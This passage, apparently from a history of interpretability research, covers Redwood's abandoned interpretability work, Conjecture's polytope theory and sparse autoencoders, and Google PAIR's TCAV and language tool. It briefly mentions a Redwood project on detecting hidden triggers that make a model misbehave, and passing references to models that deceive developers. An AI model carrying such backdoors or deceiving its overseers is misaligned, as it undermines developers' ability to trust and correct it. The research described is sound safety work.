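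The other important evidence came from work by Greenblatt, most of which Redwood never published. He had studied how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked this task, which accounted for a relatively large part of his models' error, whether or not it was likely to have a neat explanation, whereas Wang and colleagues had picked theirs partly because a simple procedure could solve it.

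He rewrote each model's calculation as a sum of effects, first of each earlier word alone and then of words in combination. He also read an enormous amount of web text to see where the model favoured one word or the other. He found a long list of small rules that corrected one another, some of which depended on whether a word had a capital letter. He saw no clear way to write them all down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's predictions except by training another model.

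Greenblatt concluded that published studies can mislead even when their experiments are sound. A researcher changes one component, sees the expected effect and claims to have explained how the model does the task. The experiment shows only that the component is part of the explanation, and many small mechanisms may account for the rest. This fits the gaps Wang and colleagues reported in their own circuit. But Greenblatt studied very small models, some with an unusual design that made the calculations easier, and he acknowledged that his results may not fully apply to larger ones.

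Redwood's leaders also asked which safety problems could be solved only by looking inside a model. For most of the problems they considered, they could think of an easier approach that didn't require an explanation people could understand. In a project on detecting hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, simple methods worked better than complicated ones that drew on causal scrubbing. By the second half of 2023, the organisation had moved on to AI control, a different kind of safety research.

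Redwood's interpretability group had leads, an agenda and a recruitment programme, REMIX, but it lacked continuity because the leaders lost faith in the work about a year after starting it.

When Greenblatt suggested on the podcast that it might have been reasonable for Redwood to avoid interpretability altogether, Shlegeris agreed that "what we should have done is not do interpretability, basically". He thinks Redwood should have spent the time working out how AI might develop and what a realistic safety plan would require, and that this would have led it to different research sooner.

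Greenblatt and Shlegeris were looking back after three years, and had since built Redwood's reputation on other work. They also blame their own methods for much of what went wrong. Greenblatt says they spent too long on software and developing techniques, and Shlegeris wishes they had run many quick experiments, like biologists with the first microscope. A better-run team might therefore have achieved more in the same field. The low scores and the muddle behind "is" and "was" are stronger evidence against the hope of fully explaining a model, though outsiders can't check most of Greenblatt's work.

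Shlegeris still thinks interpretability research is worth doing for other reasons, and believes the indirect object identification paper helped the field, if only by showing that models can be messier than researchers would like. Greenblatt now worries that Redwood may have overcorrected and become too reluctant to attempt ambitious research.

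## Conjecture: interpretability in a venture-funded startup

Conjecture, a London startup, tried to fund alignment research by selling software. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced the company on 8 April 2022, while Redwood's interpretability programme was still under way. Conjecture's interpretability team lasted about a year and published an elaborate theory, which the founders soon judged to have little practical use. It also published a hurried report on a method that many other researchers later adopted.

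### From EleutherAI to a company

Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, an online group of volunteers who trained language models and gave them away. In February 2022 the group released GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest language model anyone could freely download. The training run had crashed more than once because nobody remembered to clear space for the saved copies of the model. According to EleutherAI's history of the period, Leahy left because of this sort of problem, as he couldn't get volunteers to do boring work without paying them.

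Conjecture started in March 2022 with the three founders and five employees, and had at least 22 staff by mid-2023. It raised about $10 million in 2022. Its investors included former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who also invested in Anthropic.

In its announcement, Conjecture (2022) argued that a company with products could raise money quickly and still leave its researchers free. If many investors were interested, the founders could choose those who supported the mission and offer researchers years of security. The founders kept complete control.

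Leahy defended the plan that weekend in a public question session, *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022). He said charitable funders attached more conditions than Silicon Valley investors and didn't usually make eight-figure investments, especially in an unproven team. He wanted to be able, within five years, to turn a billion dollars into many small research teams working in parallel. He said the company would have changed its strategy if donors had offered $200 million a year for alignment work.

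Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, objected that donors already seemed to have plenty of money, that products take a lot of work, and that profitable products encourage companies to race each other. Leahy replied that a largely separate team would build the products, which would be online software running on Conjecture's own models. He also thought existing AI was capable enough for a company to make a large profit without advancing it. His reply didn't address the risk that a competitor could copy a successful product and run it on a better model, in which case Conjecture would have to train more advanced models itself or pay a rival for access to them.

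Perez also asked why the founders hadn't joined an organisation that already had large models. Leahy said they would have had to compromise on their research agenda. Like Olah, he wanted to train models to compare different sizes and see how they changed during training, though he promised not to push beyond the most advanced models of the day. The team's two main interpretability results didn't depend on training large models. One used InceptionV1 and GPT-2, which were already public, and the other used a model with only 31 million parameters.

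### Secrecy by default

Conjecture's researchers could publish only after an internal review. Leahy told adamShimi's session that some interpretability work was almost certain to produce dangerous knowledge, such as how to train models more efficiently. The policy seemed odd for people who had just given away a large language model, but Leahy answered that EleutherAI had also weighed each release, and that secrecy by default would make researchers consider the harm before publishing.

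In July 2022 the company published a policy that bound all its staff. The policy kept projects separate and gave Leahy, as chief executive, access to all of them. By November, no other organisation had publicly adopted a similar policy, although Conjecture knew of one that had done so privately.

Such a policy makes a research programme hard for outsiders to judge. A reader asked how interpretability tools could extend to more general AI systems. Leahy replied that he expected them to, but that explaining why might be dangerous, so he would need to have the explanation reviewed first. Another reader later asked what the review had concluded and got no reply in the thread. Employees could also find the programme hard to judge, since they might not know about some of the company's projects.

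### A team inside a broad research programme

The announcement described "scalable" mechanistic interpretability, which put less emphasis on circuits and more on methods that could work on models with many billions of parameters. One idea was to train a language model to label neurons, which OpenAI tried a year later. Other ideas were to find and edit facts stored in a model, and to study the general procedures it uses to learn from its prompt.

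This was one of three initial lines of research. Another treated language models as simulators of many characters, rather than as agents with goals of their own. The third was on the history and philosophy of alignment. Conjecture also ran Refine, an incubator for independent researchers. It had five participants and didn't produce the radically new research agendas the company had hoped for.

The team spent most of 2022 on its theory of polytopes, and the paper on it has eleven authors. Black and Lee Sharkey contributed equally and come first, followed by Leo Grinsztajn, Eric Winsor, Dan Braun, Jacob Merizian, Kip Parker, Carlos Ramón Guevara, Beren Millidge, Alfour and Leahy. The team was probably smaller than this, since the list includes all three founders. A researcher who defended Conjecture in 2023 and had talked to current and former staff estimated that about eight people in total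 had worked on its public research, not all of them full-time.

By November 2022, Conjecture publicly referred to its "interpretability team". The team had a published agenda and some continuity between projects. Its lead, if it had one, isn't publicly known. The company advertised for research engineers in general.

### The polytope lens

If features are directions, as the Circuits researchers proposed, a layer's activations can be pictured as an arrow from the origin. The arrow's direction shows which features are present, and its length shows how strongly. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, September 2022) argued that this picture is incomplete because neurons switch on and off.

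Suppose a layer produces two numbers, x and y, and the next layer has two neurons:

A = max(0, x − 1)

B = max(0, y)

If x is 0.8 and y is 0.5, A outputs 0 and B outputs 0.5. Doubling both inputs, to 1.6 and 1, keeps their direction the same, but A now outputs 0.6 and B outputs 1. Later layers therefore receive a different mixture and may respond to it differently. When Black and colleagues scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

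The two neurons divide the possible values of x and y into four regions, depending on which neurons are on. These regions are polytopes, shapes with flat sides. Inside each region, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Each region has a code of ones and zeros, with one digit for each neuron. The first pair of inputs above has the code 01 and the second has 11.

A real network has far too many regions to study one at a time, so Black and colleagues proposed that a feature is a group of neighbouring regions. The codes of these regions differ by only a few digits, so the network usually processes activations in them similarly.

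If this is right, small regions should have a single meaning even where individual neurons have several. The team clustered nearby activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 and found that most clusters had one meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering by the on-off codes alone also worked. But most of the directions the team found in the same networks with a standard technique had a single meaning too. One reader pointed out that similar inputs should produce similar activations anyway. A direction with several meanings that separated cleanly into regions would have been more surprising.

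The team also expected more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They measured boundary density by counting the digits that differed between two codes and dividing by the distance between the activations. In the trained network, boundaries were denser between classes. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew in later layers. An untrained network didn't show it.

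Finally, they predicted that scaling an activation up or down would change the network's classification where it crossed many boundaries. This was only partly true. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activation and the origin, but when the team scaled activations up, the classification often changed where there were few boundaries. The regions may show how far an activation can shrink before its meaning changes, but not how far it can grow.

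Transformers posed a further difficulty because they rescale their activations each time a layer reads from the residual stream. A reader suggested that this should push a model to store meaning in directions, because rescaling preserves direction but could move an activation into another region. Sharkey thought this reasonable, but replied that meaningful directions and regions could coexist, and that regions mattered only for what a purely linear account couldn't explain.

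The theory also offered no way to break a region into parts. Another reader asked how it would help someone find what photographs of sunny days have in common and apply that to a photograph of a duck. If features are directions, the answer is roughly to add the sunny-day direction to the network's representation of the duck. The team agreed that researchers would have to solve this problem before polytopes could be really useful for explaining a network.

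Black and colleagues received comments from Olah and Elhage at Anthropic, McGrath at DeepMind and Paul Christiano, among others, so a lack of expert feedback doesn't explain the project's problems. In November the founders and a colleague reviewed the company's first eight months in *Conjecture* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022). They called the current practical use of polytopes "negligible" and said they had spent too long polishing the paper. They also wrote that most of the company's work had made no meaningful progress on alignment.

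Fundraising was part of the trouble. Leahy and colleagues had spent months making their research easier for alignment funders to understand, partly because they misjudged how much this would help. They decided to run shorter projects, publish rougher results, and put more effort into products and venture capital. They said the interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in the six months before that.

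### What five organisations were asking

A week before that review, Conjecture published a summary of discussions among interpretability researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood and Conjecture. Olah, Tristan Hume, Neel Nanda, Ryan Greenblatt and William Saunders were among the commenters. The summary includes a caveat that it might not represent their views accurately, but it is good evidence that the five groups were working on many of the same problems.

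Superposition was the most prominent topic. Anthropic had suggested training models without superposition, separating the features in ordinary models after training, or combining the two, and several organisations were trying these strategies. Researchers at Anthropic hoped that a complete list of a model's features would let them check that none was dangerous. Others doubted that superposition was so central, or that anyone could solve it soon.

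They also disagreed about how tidy networks are. Some expected clear features and circuits. Others expected a tangle of correlations that nobody could reduce to concepts people understand, in which case studying a model's behaviour at a higher level might work better than tracing particular circuits. Most thought large transformers would fall somewhere in between. Greenblatt's experience with "is" and "was" at Redwood suggests that even small models can be closer to the tangle.

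A more practical question was which models everyone should study. Biologists can build on each other's work because so many of them study fruit flies and mice, and InceptionV1 had played a similar role in research on image models. For language, researchers wanted open models in several sizes, with copies saved throughout training and a record of the data used at each step. A month later EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models from 19 million to 13 billion parameters designed for studying how models develop during training. Pythia had been in preparation for close to a year, so the post can't have prompted it, but it met much of the same need.

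The post also listed ways in which interpretability could do harm, and noted that most of the work was happening outside universities.

### Recovering features that were already known

In December 2022, Conjecture's team published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report with Sharkey as lead author. The team investigated whether a simple method could separate features that a network stores in superposition.

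Because nobody knows a real language model's true features, the researchers first made artificial activations from features they had chosen. These features were 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, twice as many features as dimensions. Each activation combined about five features on average, in varying strengths. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

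They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns each activation, x, into a list of feature strengths, c, and uses the list to rebuild the activation:

c = max(0, Wx + b)

x′ = Dc

Each column of D is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, and so a possible feature. Training adjusts W, b and D to reduce

average squared error + α × average feature strength

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at a time, and α sets the strength of that penalty.

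A small example shows why the penalty helps. Suppose three features in two dimensions have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the third is present, with strength 1. The autoencoder could rebuild the activation perfectly from the first two features, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, but these add up to 1.4. Using the third feature alone gives a total of 1, so the penalty is smaller for the correct answer.

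The training did not directly reward the autoencoder for finding the true features, and the researchers had thought it might rebuild the activations well from the wrong ones. To check, they compared each true feature with the learned feature closest to it in direction, scoring the match 1 if the directions were identical and 0 if they were at right angles. They then averaged these scores over all the true features. If the best matches for three features were 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the average would be 0.8.

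The autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely when α was between about 0.03 and 0.3. The method didn't require knowing the number of true features in advance. It still worked when the autoencoder had room for up to eight times that number, although larger autoencoders needed a larger α.

With a real model, the team had no true features to compare against, so it looked for indirect signs of success. It checked whether autoencoders of different sizes found the same features. Agreement suggested that the features were correct, since autoencoders that got them wrong could do so in many different ways. The team also checked for learned features that never activated, which in the artificial data rarely appeared unless the autoencoder was too large or the penalty too high.

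The team then tried a six-layer transformer they had trained on Wikipedia, and got much less convincing results. Even when the autoencoder had room for 102,400 features, all of them activated at least once. The similarity between autoencoders of different sizes never rose above about 0.4. The researchers took this as "very weak, tentative evidence" that the model stored more than 100,000 features, over 400 for each dimension of its residual stream. If so, they warned, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training the models did.

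In a later review of Conjecture's report, Sharkey regretted publishing the 100,000 figure, because many readers had taken it too seriously. He strongly suspected that the team hadn't trained the language-model autoencoders for long enough. The experiment had stored about 15 million activations for a layer, whereas Anthropic used 8 billion for its 2023 study of a single small layer. He also thought the penalty made autoencoders underestimate feature strengths. For example, if the true strength is 2 and the loss is the squared error plus the estimated strength, the loss is lowest when the estimate is 1.5.

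Sharkey estimated that the report saved the field between a few days and four months. He later supervised *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to language models. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* used much the same approach, but its researchers described the earlier interim reports as independent work, so Conjecture can't take all the credit for Anthropic's work. Readable features also don't prove that a method has found what a network learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that common measures of autoencoder quality were broadly similar for trained transformers and ones with random weights.

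### Cognitive emulation and the critics

By the time the report came out, Conjecture was already turning to what it called cognitive emulation. It aimed to build AI systems with limited abilities that reason in ways people can follow, instead of explaining systems that reach good answers in ways unlike human reasoning. In early 2023 the company released Verbalize, a program that transcribes speech.

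Many of the interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after the change of direction. In April 2023, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* acknowledged that its authors had had little time for the project since December. Work on autoencoders continued elsewhere. That August, Apollo Research, a new safety organisation, linked to the December report in an advertisement for interpretability staff.

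In June 2023 the anonymous group that had criticised Redwood published a much harsher assessment of Conjecture. They didn't think all its research combined would meet the standard of a workshop paper. They argued that inexperienced leaders had expanded the company before finding a promising line of work, and that it had no clear plan for balancing profit and safety. They also reported that Leahy had presented the company as more product-focused to investors than to safety funders. They said their sources had asked for confidentiality, so outsiders can't check this claim. The researcher who defended Conjecture had heard from staff that Leahy was very direct with investors about reducing the risks of AI.

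Conjecture's leaders called the post a "hit piece" that relied on private conversations and outdated plans. They agreed that the company's research had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so publicly. They declined to answer line by line but offered to debate any of the critics.

The defender made a better argument for the research itself. Conjecture was trying many risky ideas quickly and had labelled its results as preliminary, so it made little sense to hold every post to the standard of a finished paper. He knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of the work on sparse autoencoders, which he said had taken about three people two weeks. The critics replied that $10 million and a team of twenty were a lot to devote to speculation, and that they had to judge an organisation by its output.

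The critics chose to look closely at the simulators post, the polytope paper and the secrecy policy, all of which Conjecture's leaders had been proud of in the autumn of 2022, before the autoencoder report. The two papers that developed the autoencoder method further came out in September and October 2023, too late for the critics to consider. These papers strengthen the case for the interpretability team, most of which had left by then, more than the case for the company's decision to change course.

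## Google Brain and PAIR: interpretability without a safety mandate

Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood and Conjecture invested in interpretability mainly because they worried about what future AI systems might do. Google Brain researchers were more concerned with models that people were already building and using. They wanted to help a developer find out why a model made a mistake, or help a doctor decide whether to rely on a model.

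Much of this work came from PAIR (People + AI Research), which Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg of Google Brain launched in July 2017. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google's new PAIR initiative focuses on the 'human side' of AI* (2017), PAIR had three main audiences, starting with the people who build AI. Been Kim, a Google Brain research scientist who often worked with Viégas and Wattenberg, made the fullest public case for this kind of interpretability.

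### Understanding a model well enough to use it

In Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), Kim divided interpretability into two branches. One studies a neural network as a scientific object, in all its "gory details". The other, her main focus, tries to give people enough understanding to use a model safely. As an analogy, she said she didn't fully understand how a chainsaw worked, but would much rather use one than a handsaw if a manual told her how to avoid cutting her finger.

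By this standard, a doctor using a program that diagnoses cancer from cell images needs to know whether it responds to the signs she would look for herself, such as fused glands, and whether it has picked up something irrelevant, such as a bluish tint in some of the images. She doesn't need a complete account of the program. Kim wanted explanations to show when a system was unsafe to use. She didn't want them to make people trust AI, because people are easy to fool. She also concentrated on models that were already trained, since Google had a lot of them and she saw little chance of persuading anyone to replace them with more interpretable ones.

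Kim was therefore concerned with safety in the everyday sense. A bad cancer classifier is also much easier to examine than a model that deceives its developers, because medical experts can usually list the concepts that should matter. Kim recalled an eye doctor who was excited by the method because she already had many hypotheses to test. But experts can test only the hypotheses they think of, and the worst faults may be ones that nobody suspects.

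### Who ran the groups in 2021 and 2022

Viégas and Wattenberg led PAIR together until Harvard hired them as professors of computer science. Harvard SEAS's *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty* says Wattenberg would start in autumn 2021 and Viégas in spring 2022. They planned to stop managing PAIR day to day but keep advising it on strategy. The Harvard Crimson (2021) described Viégas as a former Google employee, which seems to be a mistake, since the Kempner Institute's *Fernanda Viégas* lists her as both a Harvard professor and a principal scientist at Google.

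Kim stayed at Google Brain, where she was a staff research scientist in May 2022, according to TWIML AI's *Studying Machine Intelligence with Been Kim* (2022). Eleven people wrote PAIR's 2020 paper on its main software tool. Four of them (Tolga Bolukbasi, Andy Coenen, Emily Reif and Ann Yuan) also worked with Viégas, Wattenberg and Adam Pearce on a 2021 study of a language model.

PAIR had named leads, a public agenda and several years of continuous work, so it was a standing team. But interpretability was only part of its job. Stanford HAI's *Fernanda Viégas* also credits the group with fairness tools, teaching materials for non-experts and help launching TensorFlow.js, which runs machine learning on the web.

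### Concept activation vectors

Kim's best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), lets users measure how much a concept they choose matters to a model. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues described it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) and presented it at a conference in 2018. They wanted it to require little or no machine learning expertise and to work on any trained model without changing it.

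Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras.

1. **Collect examples.** The user gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In some of Kim and colleagues' tests, 30 pictures of a concept were enough.
2. **Find the boundary.** The user runs both sets through the model, records the activations in one layer, and trains a simple classifier to separate them with a straight boundary. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.
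3. **Measure the effect.** For each zebra photograph, the user calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise or lower the model's score for "zebra".

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the step raises the score.

In a layer with only two neurons, each picture is a point on a plane. Suppose the striped pictures cluster evenly around (4, 5) and the random ones around (1, 1). The boundary runs halfway between the clusters, at right angles to the line joining their centers. That line goes 3 across and 4 up, so its length is 5, and the vector scaled to length 1 is (0.6, 0.8).

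Now take a zebra photograph for which raising the first neuron's activation increases the zebra score at a rate of 2, while raising the second decreases it at a rate of 1. A small step along the vector changes the score at a rate of

(2 × 0.6) + (−1 × 0.8) = 0.4

This is positive, so stripes count in favour of "zebra" in this photograph. In another photograph the rates might be 1 and −1, which gives −0.2. The rates can differ between photographs because the later layers don't respond to every image in the same way. If the result is positive for three photographs out of four, the TCAV score is 0.75. The score ignores the size of the effect, so a result of 0.01 counts as much as a result of 10.

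Any set of pictures will produce a vector, though the vector may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. They used this check to reject a result that had made dots look important for recognizing zebras.

They applied the method to two widely used image classifiers and found that red mattered for fire engines, as expected, but also that the concept "female" mattered for aprons. They then tried it on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. Aneurysms scored fairly high for grade 1, although doctors associate them with grade 2, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight.

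TCAV tests whether the model's output is sensitive to the direction, not just whether the information is there, as the probes in DeepMind's chess study do. This doesn't prove that the concept itself is responsible for the output. If most of the striped pictures also show animals, the vector may partly represent animals. Kim later worked on a version that tried to measure causal effects directly.

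Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the method in a 2019 keynote, and *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), which studied ways to attack it, called it popular. Kim's list of publications includes CAV Camera, an Android app for creative photography that probably came out in 2022.

### The Language Interpretability Tool

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes PAIR's software for people who develop language models. The software is free, runs in a web browser and works with models from any common programming framework. After writing a short script to load a model and test data, a developer can look for patterns in the model's errors, check which words influenced a prediction, or edit a sentence and see what changes.

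In one example, the developer wants to know whether a model that classifies film reviews can handle negation. She searches the test data for "not" and finds 56 sentences, all of which the model has classified correctly. To test it further, she picks the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The tool highlights "not" and "ultimate" as important. When she deletes "not", the prediction becomes strongly positive. When she keeps "not" but changes "ultimate" to "worst", it becomes mildly positive, which suggests that the model handles the phrase correctly.

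In another example, Tenney and colleagues found a serious fault in a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to. They tested it on sentences about people in jobs where fewer than a quarter of workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model was right 83 per cent of the time for male pronouns but only 37.5 per cent for female ones. A developer can act on this result without knowing anything about the model's circuits.

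Anthropic's Garcon was also an interactive tool for examining language models, but only Anthropic's researchers could use it, whereas PAIR's tool was for any developer with a model to check. PAIR's tool could handle about 10,000 examples at a time, while Garcon could search millions of passages.

### Do the explanations work?

Google's researchers spent a lot of effort testing explanation methods, including their own. In the TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs with captions, some of which were wrong, then tested each network without the captions to find out what it relied on. They then showed 50 people saliency maps, which mark the pixels that an attribution method considers important. The participants correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were about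 as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A 2018 paper that Kim co-wrote found that some saliency maps looked the same whether the network was trained or random.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues ran a similar check on text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They had noticed that four common attribution methods could disagree completely about the same word in the same review. To find out which to believe, they added made-up words to some training examples so that the words gave away the right answer. A model trained on this data got almost every answer right on new examples with the made-up words, while a model trained on the original data did no better than chance on them. The first model must have been using the made-up words, so a good attribution method should rank them as the most important.

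The team measured the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top. For BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018, a simple method based on the size of the gradient (how fast the output changes as each word's representation changes) scored at least 0.99 in seven of nine tests and at least 0.87 in the other two. On the LSTM, an older kind of network, the same method scored only about 0.5 in six of the nine. Another method scored perfectly on the LSTM when a single word gave away the answer, but as low as 0.35 when the clue needed two words. Bastings and colleagues recommended the gradient method for finding simple shortcuts in BERT, but their broader finding was that developers can't assume a method that worked on one model will work on another.

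In both studies, the researchers knew what the methods were supposed to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when the user does not know this. Kim was the senior author, with co-authors at MIT and Stanford. The team trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a false clue in one category of each. In the hand X-rays, a hospital tag appeared on all the images of children before puberty. For other models, the clue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the clue to other images made it choose the linked category more than 85 per cent of the time.

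On X-rays with the tag, all four attribution methods highlighted the tag, but they also tended to highlight it for a normal model that wasn't using it. On X-rays without the tag, Adebayo and colleagues found nothing in the explanations that would alert a user to the fault. For three of the four methods, the explanations from the faulty and normal models were only weakly similar, but an engineer who has only the faulty model can't make that comparison.

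They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and asked them to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible false clues. The median ratings for the faulty model were:

| Explanation shown | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
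| Attribution (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 2 | 3 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the model. This is good evidence for Kim's claim that TCAV helps experts who have a hypothesis, and it confirms that relying on their hypotheses is a weakness. TCAV couldn't detect the blurred background even with a warning. That November, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to measure the same ability and argued that some methods may detect unknown clues after all.

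One PAIR study directly challenged the safety teams' practice of working out what a neuron does from the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on a neuron in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were about historical events and began with dates, and in novels they were about neither subject.

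The team then examined 25 neurons using four collections of text. Two people looked at each set of ten top sentences, and both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets, compared with 14 per cent for sentences chosen at random. However, the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections. Random directions in the layer produced patterns 82 per cent of the time, although there was no reason to think they meant anything.

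Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the most extreme sentences in almost any direction resemble each other. A reader made much the same objection to Conjecture's polytope clusters the following year. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised checking every interpretation on several collections of text. Their result weakens the study of curve detectors less, because Cammarata and colleagues also examined the weights and built a working copy by hand.

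### How far apart were the two camps?

Google's researchers judged an explanation by whether it helped someone notice a fault or make a better decision. The safety teams more often asked whether it correctly predicted what would happen when they altered the network, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2's attention heads. An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. A perfect list of attention heads would be of little use to a doctor, and TCAV can expose a bad classifier without showing how the classifier works. The main interpretability papers from Anthropic, Redwood and Conjecture in these years contain nothing like Adebayo and colleagues' 200-person study. Redwood came closest in its other line of research, when it timed contractors with and without a tool that highlighted influential words.

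Google's researchers also published more conventionally than the other groups. Kim published most of her papers at the big machine-learning conferences, such as ICLR and NeurIPS, which she helped to organise. By contrast, Anthropic put its main interpretability papers on its own website, OpenAI's Clarity team published the Circuits series in the online journal Distill, and Conjecture posted its work on online forums.

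In other ways the two camps overlapped a great deal. TCAV and the Circuits series both treated a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, and Bolukbasi and colleagues cited the Circuits work as one of the reasons for their experiment. Several people also worked on both sides:

| Person | Connection with Google's groups | Work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Wattenberg | Co-founded PAIR; co-author on TCAV | Core contributor to Anthropic's toy models, from Harvard |
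| Been Kim | Led the work on TCAV | Co-author of the chess study with DeepMind |
| Adam Pearce | Joint first author of the BERT study | Co-author of the chess study |
| Chris Olah | Worked at Google Brain; shared code with the TCAV team | Led Clarity, then interpretability at Anthropic |

They also had curiosity in common. Wattenberg told Harvard SEAS that how deep learning works was a "very basic scientific problem" and appealing in its own right, and Olah had said much the same of his own work.

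By 2022 Kim was also moving towards the branch of interpretability she had once left to others. In her keynote at ICLR that spring, *Beyond interpretability*, she argued that researchers needed to study AI models as scientific objects, both on their own and with people. She developed the point in *Been Kim*, an essay looking ahead to 2023. She wrote that many explanation tools had behaved unexpectedly because researchers had built them by trial and error. Drug developers also rely on trials, but they have biology to guide them, and she thought interpretability needed a science of its own. Olah had made a similar comparison with biology two years earlier.

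Kim still had a different goal. She hoped people and machines would eventually share a language, so that people could learn from AI as well as check it. To that end, she helped teach AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters. Later, *Position* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposed inventing new words for concepts that only people or only machines have. She also wrote a paper with Jack Clark of Anthropic, Paul Christiano and others on how to test models for extreme risks. After Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023, Kim and PAIR were in the same company, Google DeepMind, as Neel Nanda's interpretability team.

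## Inside a frontier developer or outside one?

Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind did interpretability research while also training some of the most capable models of the time. Redwood and Conjecture did it without frontier models of their own.

The main argument for working inside a frontier developer is access to its largest models, computing power and engineers. Researchers there might also be able to stop the company from releasing something dangerous. One argument for working outside is that people with no product to defend can say plainly when a method fails. Another is that a group without frontier models does little to speed up AI development.

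Redwood was an outsider in this sense, but Conjecture was less clearly one. It planned to sell software that ran on its own models. Thomas and Eli, who surveyed alignment research groups for the AI Alignment Forum in 2022, understood that Conjecture was training models larger than any the public could download.

### Staff, money and models

Thomas and Eli's survey has the most useful head counts for that year. They spent about 75 hours on it, called it a best guess, and expected some errors, which they hoped readers would correct. They did not count interpretability researchers separately, so the figures in the interpretability column come from contribution statements and other people's recollections. An asterisk marks an estimate.

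| Organisation | Interpretability staff, 2022 | Total staff, 2022 | Funding | Models studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 4 core researchers* | About 40 in April; about 35 technical staff in late summer* | $704 million in two rounds | Its own transformers, from tiny to large |
| OpenAI | Unknown | About 130 researchers, 30 of them in alignment* | Company budget; interpretability's share unknown | InceptionV1 and CLIP, until April 2021 |
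| DeepMind | Unknown | Over 1,000, with 20 to 25 in the two alignment teams* | Google's budget; interpretability's share unknown | AlphaZero; compiled transformers |
| Redwood | 6 to 8* | 12 to 15 research staff* | About $21 million | GPT-2 small; models with two to four layers |
| Conjecture | Up to 8* | About 20* | About $10 million | InceptionV1; GPT-2; a transformer with 31 million parameters |

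The Redwood estimate assumes that about half of Redwood's researchers worked on interpretability after it split in two. The Conjecture figure of eight counts everyone who worked on its public research, so the interpretability team was probably smaller. The Anthropic figure counts only the core contributors to one paper and leaves out the engineers who kept the models running.

Even with these uncertainties, the table suggests that Anthropic may not have had many more people doing interpretability research than Redwood or Conjecture, although it had raised over 30 times as much money as Redwood and about 70 times as much as Conjecture. Its advantage was in the models its researchers could study and the colleagues who could help them. How much this advantage helped depends on whether the research needed those models and colleagues.

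### Which results needed a company's models?

The table below lists the five organisations' main results from 2021 and 2022 and the size of the model used for each. The last column gives a judgement on whether a university group with a few GPUs could have obtained or trained a suitable model at the time.

| Result | Organisation | Model and size | Possible at a university? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written copy of the curve detectors | OpenAI | InceptionV1, about 10,000 neurons | Yes |
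| Neurons that respond to a subject in pictures or text | OpenAI | CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images | Not at first |
| Chess concepts | DeepMind | AlphaZero, 20 blocks of two layers | Not with AlphaZero itself |
| Account of attention-only transformers | Anthropic | One or two layers | Yes |
| Induction heads and in-context learning | Anthropic | 34 transformers, the largest with about 13 billion parameters | Only for the small models |
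| Activation function that makes neurons easier to read | Anthropic | Models trained with and without it at several sizes | Only for the small models |
| Demonstration of superposition | Anthropic | 15 parameters in the simplest example | Yes |
| Circuit for choosing a name | Redwood | GPT-2 small, about 124 million parameters | Yes |
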